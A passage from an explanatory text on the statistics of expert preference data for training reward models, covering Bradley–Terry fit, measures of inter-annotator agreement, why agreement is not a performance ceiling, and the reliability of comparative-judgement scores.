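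Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only records of which answer won can always select the best available model. Their proof constructs a case in which two sets of preferences fit the data equally well but have different best models. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, or how much worse the selected model would be.

To collect the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They gathered more than 25,000 judgements on public chatbot conversations. The labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. After adjusting for how freely each person used the money scale, Whitfill and Slocum found that the amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, with fewer extreme values. They present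 this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The logistic curve in the model describes how impressions of one pair vary around its true gap. The amounts came from thousands of pairs with different true gaps, and the model does not restrict how those gaps are distributed. A more useful result of theirs is that a model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some advantage was likely, since only one model had seen payments before, but the result does suggest that the amounts contain information that choices lack. The payments were also hypothetical, and a doctor might struggle to put a price on a safer answer for someone else's patient.

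Sun and colleagues require less of the scores. If a developer generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best one, only the order of the scores matters. Any reward model that ranks the answers correctly will select the same one, even if the differences between its scores are badly distorted. They also argue that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential, and propose training an ordinary classifier to predict which answers win.

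The reply works for choosing one answer from a list, but reinforcement learning uses the scores differently. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its starting version, and Raheja and Pochhi give the solution to this standard problem:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, a score gap of 1 makes the better answer about 7 times as likely as the other. A gap of 3 makes it about 400 times as likely. The order is the same in both cases, but the trained models would behave very differently. A developer who uses the scores this way is relying on their size, and the choices alone say little about whether that size reflects clinical importance.

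### When the data fit, and what happens when they don't

The model may be wrong even about how often experts choose each answer. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar work out when Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences and what training produces when they can't.

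Their condition for an exact fit is that we can give every answer a positive number h such that, for every pair that experts compared,

(how often A beats B) / (how often B beats A) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then the logarithm of h. Pukdee and colleagues connect this formula to how someone might have produced the data. Suppose each prompt has two bags of answers, one of winners and one of losers. If every record consists of one answer drawn from each bag, and the two draws are independent, the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners' bag to its share of the losers' bag.

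Suppose answer A makes up 40% of the winners' bag and 10% of the losers' bag, and answer B makes up 30% of each. A record in which A beats B has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and one in which B beats A has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A therefore wins 0.12 / 0.15 = 80% of their comparisons. The scores are log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39 for A and log(0.3 / 0.3) = 0 for B, and under the model a gap of 1.39 also gives A an 80% chance of beating B.

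Whenever the model fits a set of preferences, we can also construct two bags that would produce the same percentages, but the real data need not have come from anything like them. Independent draws therefore guarantee that the model fits, but a lack of independence only suggests that it may not.

Pukdee and colleagues give the example of making the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. A developer might ask a doctor to correct a language model's reply, then store the correction as the winner. The winner then depends heavily on the loser, much as B and C did in the spelling example. Pukdee and colleagues add that independence is hard to check in data as complex as text.

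A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the scores measure what a developer wants. PrivMedChat pairs a physician's reply with a language model's, and these pairs come close to the two-bag picture because the two sources work separately. A Bradley–Terry model could fit them very well, but its scores would measure how much more likely an answer is to have come from a physician than from the language model, not whether the answer is clinically sound.

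Training produces scores even when no scores fit the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, these scores give the predictions closest to the true preference percentages. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted percentage equals the true one and grows as the two move apart. They weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

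Because of this weighting, the fitted scores can depend on how the comparisons were collected. Suppose doctors prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70%, and A to C only 60%. The table shows the closest Bradley–Terry fit for three ways of collecting the comparisons.

| Pair | True preference | All pairs equally common | A–C ten times rarer than the others | A–C ten times more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
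| A over B | 70% | 60% | 68% | 56% |
| B over C | 70% | 60% | 68% | 56% |
| A over C | 60% | 70% | 82% | 61% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model makes A's win over C the largest of the three, when it is actually the smallest. The model gets A's total right, because its 60% against B and 70% against C add up to the same as the actual 70% and 60%, but it divides the wins wrongly between B and C. In the other two columns, it fits the common pairs well and the rest less well. The doctors' preferences are the same in all three columns, so the gap between A and C changes only because the developer changed which pairs to show them.

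More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with known true preferences. They trained models on two sets of preferences, one that fitted the Bradley–Terry formula and one that they had altered so that it didn't. The closest-fitting scores were the same for both sets. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores had moved close to those scores in both cases, but the predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points for the first set and 6.6 points for the second.

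### Why one label per pair cannot settle it

Comparisons of a single pair of answers can never contradict the model, because the gap between the two scores can be chosen to fit the result. If 70% of doctors prefer A to B, a gap of about 0.85 reproduces that, and if 99% do, a gap of about 4.6 does. The data can contradict the model only when comparisons overlap, such as when doctors have compared three answers to the same prompt in all three possible pairs.

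Each combination also needs many judgements. A researcher would need roughly a hundred judgements of A against C to tell whether doctors prefer A 84.5% of the time or 75%, and more to allow for uncertainty in the other two percentages. The usual dataset has two answers and one label per prompt, so it contains no third answer and no percentages. The same label could come from experts who would split 55 to 45 or from experts who would all agree.

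Formal tests of the model need richer data. Makur and Singh (2024) designed the test in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* for datasets with a fixed number of comparisons for each pair. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, notes that a standard way of checking fit assumes that every person makes every comparison, and that missing comparisons cause problems.

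A neural reward model links different prompts through their text, so a developer can at least check its predictions on new pairs. But with only one label per pair, the developer cannot tell why the model and the expert disagree. Suppose the model agrees with the expert's label on 70% of new pairs. If experts would split 70 to 30 on each pair, no model could do better. If they would be nearly unanimous, the model is missing something, perhaps because it has learned the wrong features or because one score per answer is not enough.

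## Measuring agreement between experts

A developer who has several experts judge the same two answers can at least see how often they disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgements on 5,651 pairs of long research reports that language models had written on topics such as law, business, science and health. Three experts, drawn in rotating combinations from a pool of 16, judged each pair. Each expert chose the report she preferred overall, and the majority choice became the label.

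These were experts in a loose sense. Lv and colleagues required a master's degree and the ability to read long reports critically, but most people would expect more of someone judging an answer about blood pressure. The dataset is still a useful example because it is large and the paper reports several measures of agreement.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two experts make the same choice. In Lv and colleagues' dataset it was 71.4%. Two people flipping coins would agree 50% of the time, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds.

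Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons why raw agreement is hard to compare between studies. People agree more often by chance when they have fewer options, or when one option is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong in one of two categories, two people who assign categories at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of items.

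Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when people always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as we would expect by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people, correcting for the agreement expected by chance given how often each person uses each category. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30% of the remarks as statements and the other labels 40%. If they had sorted at random at those rates, both would have chosen "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of remarks and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35.

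Fleiss' kappa works for any number of people. It ignores who made each judgement and uses the pooled share of each option to calculate chance agreement. For observed agreement, it takes each item and counts how many of the possible pairings of judges agree:

agreement on one item = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of people who judged the item, and nⱼ is the number who chose option j. With three experts and two reports, the formula gives 1 if all three choose the same report and 1/3 if they split two to one. Lv and colleagues' experts were unanimous on 57.8% of comparisons, which would give an average of 0.578 + 0.422/3 = 71.9%. That is half a point above the reported 71.4%, perhaps because a few comparisons had more than three judgements.

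If experts choose the left and right reports equally often, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%, and the formula simplifies:

κ = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428

This equals the Fleiss' kappa that Lv and colleagues report, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.412 to 0.444. Kappa is not very sensitive here to the balance between the sides. It would have been 0.40 if experts had chosen one side 60% of the time. For balanced comparisons without ties, kappa is raw agreement on a different scale.

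Lv and colleagues call their result "moderate agreement", using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) objects that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for evaluating AI. He prefers the advice of Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, who treated 0.8 as the level for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. On balanced comparisons, those levels require raw agreement of 90% and about 83%. Such thresholds suit tasks where everyone is supposed to apply the same definition, but it is less clear that experts who legitimately want different things from a report should have to reach them.

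Agreement also varied by topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If the sides were balanced within each topic, these values correspond to raw agreement ranging from about 75% in law to 67% in the arts. Lv and colleagues suggest that claims about law are easier to verify and that judgements about the arts are more subjective. The two reports on an arts question may also have been equally good more often.

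### What counts as chance

Kappa can change a lot depending on how a researcher labels the options. Suppose two doctors compare physicians' replies with a language model's. Each prefers the physician's reply in 90% of pairs, and they agree on 85%.

The same choices by the doctors can give different values of kappa, depending on how the researcher labels them. If she labels each choice "physician" or "model", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% and kappa is 0.17. If she labels each choice "left" or "right", and the software placed the replies at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70.

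The lower figure excludes the agreement we would expect from the doctors' shared preference for physicians' replies. It is useful for checking whether the doctors notice the same exceptions to that preference. The higher figure is more informative for training a reward model, because the shared preference is itself agreement about which replies are better, and a model trained on these pairs would learn it.

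*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions for language models, gives a real example of lopsided categories. Three annotators sorted items in several languages into two categories. In Danish, they were unanimous on 84% of items and raw agreement was 89%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to handle lopsided categories better, was 0.88. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could conclude that the annotators agreed very well or barely at all, depending on which number it was.

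### Rotating experts, ties and strengths

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For a simple choice between two answers, each disagreement counts as 1, and alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing between agreement measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two people and no missing data. This is not quite right, because alpha pools the two people's choices. The error makes little difference for the 100 remarks, where Cohen's kappa is 0.348 and alpha is 0.344.

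Alpha is more useful when some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose doctors use a five-option scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and a researcher numbers the options from −2 to 2. A common choice is to count each disagreement as the squared difference between the numbers. Two doctors who say "A much better" and "A slightly better" have a disagreement of 1, while two who say "A much better" and "B much better" have a disagreement of 16. An unweighted kappa would count both disagreements equally.

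The table combines advice from James and Caban, applied to comparisons.

| Who judges | What they can choose | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The same two experts throughout | A or B | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two experts throughout | Ties or ordered strengths too | Weighted kappa, or alpha with graded disagreement |
| Three or more per comparison, fixed or rotating | A or B | Fleiss' kappa |
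| Three or more per comparison, fixed or rotating | Ties or ordered strengths too | Alpha with graded disagreement |
| A number that varies between comparisons | Any of these | Alpha |

Lv and colleagues rotated their experts, but each comparison had three judgements and no option for a tie, so Fleiss' kappa was a good choice. Artstein warns in a later chapter on annotation that one coefficient for a whole dataset can mask differences between annotators and between easy and hard items. The rotation also lets researchers check whether certain experts disagree unusually often, because the 16 experts form 120 possible pairs and, if the rotation was even, each pair judged about 141 of the same comparisons.

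Raw agreement depends on how researchers count ties, as with the wireframes of buildings. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students re-annotate 720 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of chatbot replies. Two students judged each comparison, choosing A, B or neither. The following figures all describe the same choices.

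| How to count "no preference" | Agreement |
|---|---|
| As a third option that both must choose | 59% |
| As half agreement with A or B | 70% |
| Leave out comparisons where either student chose it | 72% |
| As full agreement with anything | 81% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev report the 59% and the 81%. The other two figures, which are not in their paper, follow from these and the 20% of responses that were "no preference". The weighted kappa was 0.40.

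### Does disagreement come from the answers or from the task?

Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly wanted to find out why people disagree. Some comparisons might be hard for everyone, or the way people are asked might make them hard. To tell which, they had the same students rate each reply separately from 1 to 5 at a different time. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

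Students agreed only slightly more when they compared the replies directly than when they rated them. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the ratings into choices, two students made the same choice 54% of the time and kappa was 0.38, against 59% and 0.40 for direct comparisons. Individual students were also not very consistent between formats. A student's direct choice matched the one implied by her own ratings 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched each other. Some of the mismatches involved "no preference", and her direct choice and her ratings favoured opposite replies only 12% of the time.

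The replies that caused disagreement also changed with the format. Disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement on the same item in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few comparisons are ambiguous for everyone, and that difficulty depends more on task design than on the items.

The conclusion about items may be too strong, because two people's judgements give only a very rough measure of how contested a comparison is. Suppose 43% of comparisons were so clear that everyone agreed, and the other 57% were so ambiguous that everyone chose at random. If two people judged them all twice, afresh each time, their disagreements in the two rounds would have a correlation of only about 0.30, because people who choose at random still agree half the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the size of disagreements instead of counting them, so 0.30 is only a rough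 guide. Still, with a correlation of 0.2, many comparisons could be hard in either format. More judgements per item would be needed to settle the question.

Their study gives a reason to be cautious about cleaning data. When they removed the items with the largest disagreements, the kappa for direct choices rose from 0.40 to 0.64, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, and it did not make the students any more reliable.

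### Published figures

Researchers have published raw agreement on language-model comparisons since the early days of RLHF. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Caban reports 72–77% agreement among 40 contractors who ranked outputs. More recent studies have used professionals and much longer pieces of work, and their figures are very similar.

| Study | Date | Design | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
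|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT paper, according to Caban | 2022 | 40 contractors ranking outputs | 72–77% | Not given |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 33 graduate students, two per comparison, "no preference" allowed | 59% (81% if "no preference" always counts as agreement) | Weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (GDPval) | 2025 | Professionals judging work in their own occupation, usually three per output, ties count half | 70.8% | Not given |
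| Lv and colleagues | 2026 | 16 experts, three per comparison, no ties | 71.4% | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, is probably the closest study to expert comparison in medicine, although it covers 44 occupations. It gave language models tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, such as preparing a financial forecast or an engineering design. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's output sometimes included its name and other models had recognisable writing styles.

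Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0. They defined agreement between two professionals as 1 minus the difference between their scores. They say kappa and alpha are "less directly applicable" to ordered scores like these. That is true of the unweighted kappas, but alpha was designed to handle ordered scores, and they could have used it here.

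A correction for chance would have helped to interpret one of their results. Professionals agreed most often when judging the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to distinguish and less likely to win. A low win rate raises agreement even if the professionals notice nothing about individual pieces of work. If each professional prefers the human's work 90% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, as in the example of the physicians' replies.

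Later work on the same tasks has also relied on raw agreement. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses a language model as the judge. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so this is weak evidence that the model can replace the experts. The figure also doesn't measure how often the experts agree with each other.

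The similarity between the figures around 70% is partly a coincidence. Agreement depends on which pairs the researchers choose as well as on who judges them. Lv and colleagues removed obviously weak reports and kept the best two for each question, which makes disagreement more likely. For *Omni-Reward*, a benchmark for reward models covering text, images, audio and video, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge each pair and discarded 15% of the data because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Agreement on the remaining pairs would be high even if the annotators were unreliable. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure of 70% from a table like this applies to doctors comparing medical answers.

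### How often papers report a suitable measure

An older audit, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), examined machine-learning papers in social computing. Of the papers in which several people had labelled the same items, 70% reported an agreement metric. The audit did not record whether the metric was suitable.

Caban tried to judge the suitability of agreement coefficients in 55 papers on evaluating AI systems, particularly agents that carry out tasks. He found that 11 papers (20%) used a coefficient that fitted their design and explained how to interpret it. Another 11 used one that did not fit, such as an unweighted kappa for ratings on a five-point scale. Two chose a suitable coefficient but gave no proper standard for interpreting it.

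Caban counts 26 of 55 papers (47%) as having no chance-corrected coefficient. He lists another five separately because they gave raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance either. By his own categories, the total should be 31, or 56%.

These percentages don't describe the field as a whole. Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 collected no ratings. Many of the rest used automatic scoring, where there may be no second judge. Caban and three language models each coded all the papers, and they agreed more on which coefficient a paper reported (alpha = 0.834) than on whether the paper had used it correctly (alpha = 0.549). The share of papers judged to have a problem ranged from 61% to 84%, depending on the coder. It seems safe to conclude that missing coefficients are common in well-known work, but not that four papers in five have such a problem.

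### Agreement is not a ceiling for a model

Lv and colleagues trained a model to write criteria for judging research reports. In 65.68% of new comparisons, scores based on these criteria favoured the report that experts preferred. Experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. They conclude that their model has closed most of the gap to this bound, and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous comparisons.

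This is a common mistake. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) is a version of it. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022), Richie, Grover and Tsui list many later papers and university lectures that repeat it.

The problem is that either of two experts can make an error, and an error by one usually makes them disagree. A perfect model makes no errors, so it disagrees with an expert only when the expert is wrong. A short calculation, which is not in Lv and colleagues' paper, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each expert independently gets it wrong with probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

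(1 − e)² + e² = 0.714

The solution below one half is e = 0.173. A perfect model would therefore match a single expert about 82.7% of the time.

Lv and colleagues tested their model against majority votes, which are more accurate than single experts. A majority of three is right when all three experts are right or exactly one is wrong:

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)² = 0.92

If experts make independent errors of this kind, a perfect model would score about 92% on their test, and a model that scored 65.68% could still improve by about 26 percentage points.

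The assumption of one right answer and equal error rates is convenient but unlikely to be exactly true. We can drop it and still show that agreement isn't a ceiling. Let p be the share of all suitable experts who would choose answer A. Two experts drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random expert with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. For every comparison:

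max(p, 1 − p) ≥ p² + (1 − p)²

The right-hand side is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by p and 1 − p themselves, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Because the inequality holds for each comparison, it also holds for the mean over a dataset.

| Share of experts who prefer A | Two experts agree | Best possible model matches one expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
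| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two columns are equal only when experts are unanimous or evenly split. Lv and colleagues would therefore be right about the upper bound of 71.4% only if experts were unanimous on 42.8% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. In any other case, a model could score higher. The highest possible agreement is between 71.4% and 82.7% with a single expert, and between 71.4% and 92% with the majority vote of three experts.

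Three judgements per comparison can't show where in that range the answer lies, because both extremes would produce the same share of unanimous votes. A fourth expert would help, because four experts would split two against two about 12% of the time if they all had the same 17.3% error rate on every comparison, but about 21% of the time if the comparisons were a mixture of some on which all experts agree and others on which experts are evenly divided.

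GDPval reports that its automated grader agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader was therefore about five points below the professionals, but it may not be five points below the best possible grader.

Richie and colleagues demonstrated the point with simulations. In the simplest one, two annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a feature of each item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. The annotators had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while a model trained on their combined labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with them. The model did better because it learned the underlying pattern and did not reproduce the annotators' random variation. It could still agree with the annotators more than they agreed with each other when their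 thresholds differed, but it agreed with them less when they relied heavily on information it lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems whose performance exceeded the agreement between annotators.

Low agreement is still a warning sign, since agreement between annotators had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's performance across the simulations. But a model's accuracy can exceed the usual agreement between experts without the model being better than they are. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On one dataset, their accuracy was higher than the 82–88% agreement that earlier studies had found between experts. The paper attributes this to a single team having labelled the dataset, so that a model could learn to reproduce that team's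 judgement.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that accuracy against pooled human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. This bound can't hold when experts share an error, as the five doctors with the outdated dosing guideline did.

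## How reliable the fitted scores are

The agreement rate between two experts measures how consistent single choices are. A fitted score combines many choices, so it can be much more stable. Suppose one essay is better than another, and each judge independently picks the better one 70% of the time. Two judges then agree only 58% of the time. But a majority of 21 judges picks the better essay 97% of the time, so two separate panels of 21 would agree about 95% of the time.

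Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, found a similar tolerance for noise in simulated rankings. When judges were moderately noisy, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Most of the evidence on real scores comes from education, where researchers call marking by pairwise comparison "comparative judgement". Judges compare each piece of pupils' work with many others, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into scores, which can serve as marks.

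*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early large trial at Goldsmiths, University of London. Pupils from 17 schools produced 357 digital portfolios in a seven-hour design task. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, which was about 19 per portfolio and less than 6% of the possible pairs.

Researchers usually report the scale separation reliability (SSR) of such scores, which is the share of their variance that is not estimation error:

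SSR = (variance of fitted scores − average squared standard error) / variance of fitted scores

A score's standard error estimates its uncertainty under the Bradley–Terry model and shrinks as judges make more comparisons. In the Goldsmiths trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 units and a typical standard error of about 0.67, a ratio of 4.45. The SSR was therefore 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95.

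Because the SSR depends on the model's own estimate of its error, researchers also measure split-half reliability, which is a more direct check. They divide the judges into two groups, fit scores to each group's choices separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, did this for 27 datasets, splitting the judges in every possible way, or in 1,000 ways if the group was large. The average SSR was 0.80, with an average of 27 comparisons per item. The table shows some of these datasets.

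| Work judged | Judges | Comparisons per item | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections on a medical internship | 9 professors of medicine | 19 | 0.77 |
| The same reflections | 35 laypeople | 30 | 0.67 |
| Job applicants' CVs | 7 HR consultants | 22 | 0.88 |
| The same CVs | 51 psychology students | 15 | 0.62 |
| School essays about having children | 55 teachers | 18 | 0.81 |
| School essays about organ donation | 52 teachers | 13 | 0.74 |

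The professors of medicine made fewer comparisons than the laypeople but produced more reliable scores, which is encouraging for anyone paying for doctors' time. However, the professors were judging reflective writing, and doctors might agree less about advice to a patient.

Verhavert and colleagues conclude that the SSR is a good measure of how well one group of judges' scores would match another's. That seems fair on average but generous for any single assessment. In their comparison, the SSR from one half of the judges could plausibly differ from the correlation between the halves by 0.25 to 0.3 in either direction. They count differences of up to 0.3 as small, but an SSR of 0.8 could then accompany a correlation of only 0.5. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and also accept the SSR as a stand-in for agreement between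 groups of judges, but they recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

Recommendations for the number of comparisons vary widely. According to *A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019), which covers 49 assessments, an SSR of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item and an SSR of 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear and colleagues say ten are generally enough. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma recommend 41 in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022).

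The figure of 41 is higher partly because Crompvoets and colleagues were studying how many comparisons researchers need before they can trust the SSR itself. They simulated comparisons between items with known true scores, so they could calculate the true reliability, which is the squared correlation between true and fitted scores. In their hardest relevant case, with 20 items of fairly similar quality, it took 41 comparisons per item for the SSR to be no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of simulations. Narrowing that margin to 0.05 took 72. Scores based on ten comparisons per item may well be reliable, but the SSR is then a less dependable estimate of their reliability.

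### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

We learn very little from comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one, because we already know which will win. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first essay wins. This product is 0.25 when the essays are evenly matched and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning.

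Adaptive comparative judgement uses earlier results to choose close matches. The Goldsmiths software paired portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It then aimed for pairs whose scores differed by about 0.67, which gives the better portfolio a two in three chance of winning.

Early results are partly luck, which is a problem when they determine later pairings. For example, four essays might be identical, with judges who are effectively tossing coins. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. If the winners then meet each other and the losers do the same, the second round always ends with one essay on two wins, two on one win, and one on none. This looks like a sensible ranking, although the essays are the same. If A had met D and C had met B in the second round instead, both first-round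 losers would have had a one in four chance of winning together. All four essays would then have had one win each, and the model would have correctly given them equal scores.

With more essays and more rounds, the inflation develops as follows:

1. Some essays win early comparisons by luck, and the software moves them into a higher group.
2. They now mostly meet other lucky winners. An essay that wins only half of these comparisons keeps its high score, because its opponents have high scores too.
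3. The gaps between groups add up. If the top group has won 75% of its comparisons with the middle group, and the middle group has won 75% of its comparisons with the bottom group, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the top group would beat the bottom group 90% of the time. The true figure is 50%, but the software rarely makes the comparisons that would reveal this.
4. The standard errors remain small, because the model counts close matches as highly informative.

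The variance of the fitted scores is then too large and the estimated error too small. Both mistakes raise the SSR.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. The 0.95 from Goldsmiths may therefore be inflated, although we can't tell from the simulation by how much.

Kimbell describes a later investigation by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who worked on the same software. They simulated judgements of 100 items over 40 rounds, varying how much the items differed and how closely the software matched them. The SSR was too high in the first ten rounds or so, and close matching made the problem worse when judges were inconsistent. But when judges could discriminate well, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

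Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing items whose scores differ by 1.5 to 2.5 units and waiting for 12 to 15 rounds before trusting the SSR. Bramley told Kimbell he thought this approach was sensible, but asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

The fitted scores can also be biased. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) tested four statistical adjustments for reducing this bias, using simulated assessments of 100 items with 20 comparisons per item. All four worked well with random pairing, but only one was effective with Swiss pairing. That adjustment treats every item as having won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other item. This probably helps because it adds comparisons between the top and bottom of the ranking, which adaptive methods such as Swiss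 pairing tend to leave out.

Kimbell also reports a case with real judges, in which two teams ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Adaptive pairing may have inflated the SSR, or the teams may have had different ideas of a good essay. The gap is not always so large. In two mathematics assessments that used the same software, the SSR was around 0.9 and separate rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87.

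A developer could create the same problem by using a reward model's current scores to choose pairs of answers with similar scores for doctors to compare. Including some randomly chosen pairs would let the developer check for this.

### How many experts to average

When experts give ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) plays a similar role to the SSR. For one expert's rating of each answer, it is:

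ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error variance)

In Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists, the single-rater ICC was 0.269, so about 27% of the variance in one psychiatrist's ratings came from differences between the answers.

If three experts rate each answer and we average their ratings, the real differences between answers stay the same. The error variance falls to a third, provided that the experts' errors are independent:

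0.269 / (0.269 + 0.731/3) = 0.525

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of experts, k:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

| Experts per answer | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.648 |
| 11 | 0.802 |
| 25 | 0.902 |

A reliability of 0.8 requires about 11 experts, and 0.9 requires about 25. A developer who has three psychiatrists would need to find about eight more to reach 0.8.

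The formula also helps to interpret split-half reliability. Each half contains only half of the judgements, so its scores are less reliable than those from the full group. If the two halves' scores correlate at 0.67, the formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80 for the full group's scores. We can also apply it roughly to numbers of comparisons. For the reflections on medical internships, we can estimate that laypeople would need about 50 comparisons per text to match the reliability that the professors achieved with 19.

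### A stable average of a divided panel

Averaging removes only independent error. A mistake that all the experts share, like the five doctors' outdated dose, counts as a real difference between answers and raises the ICC.

Averaging experts' ratings reduces random error, but it can also hide lasting differences in what the experts value. Suppose a panel contains 50 doctors who rate like Doctor A and 50 who rate like Doctor B. Their average ratings are 6.5 for answer 1, 6.5 for answer 2 and 3.5 for answer 3. Another panel with the same mix would give almost the same averages, so the averages are very reliable. But they show a tie between answers 1 and 2, even though no doctor on the panel thinks those answers are equally good.

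The Spearman–Brown formula correctly predicts how closely another panel's average would match this one's, treating the experts as a random sample from a larger group. With only three doctors, one type is always in the majority, so which answer is rated better depends on whom the developer recruited. A larger panel removes that dependence, but its average still doesn't represent the judgement of any individual doctor.

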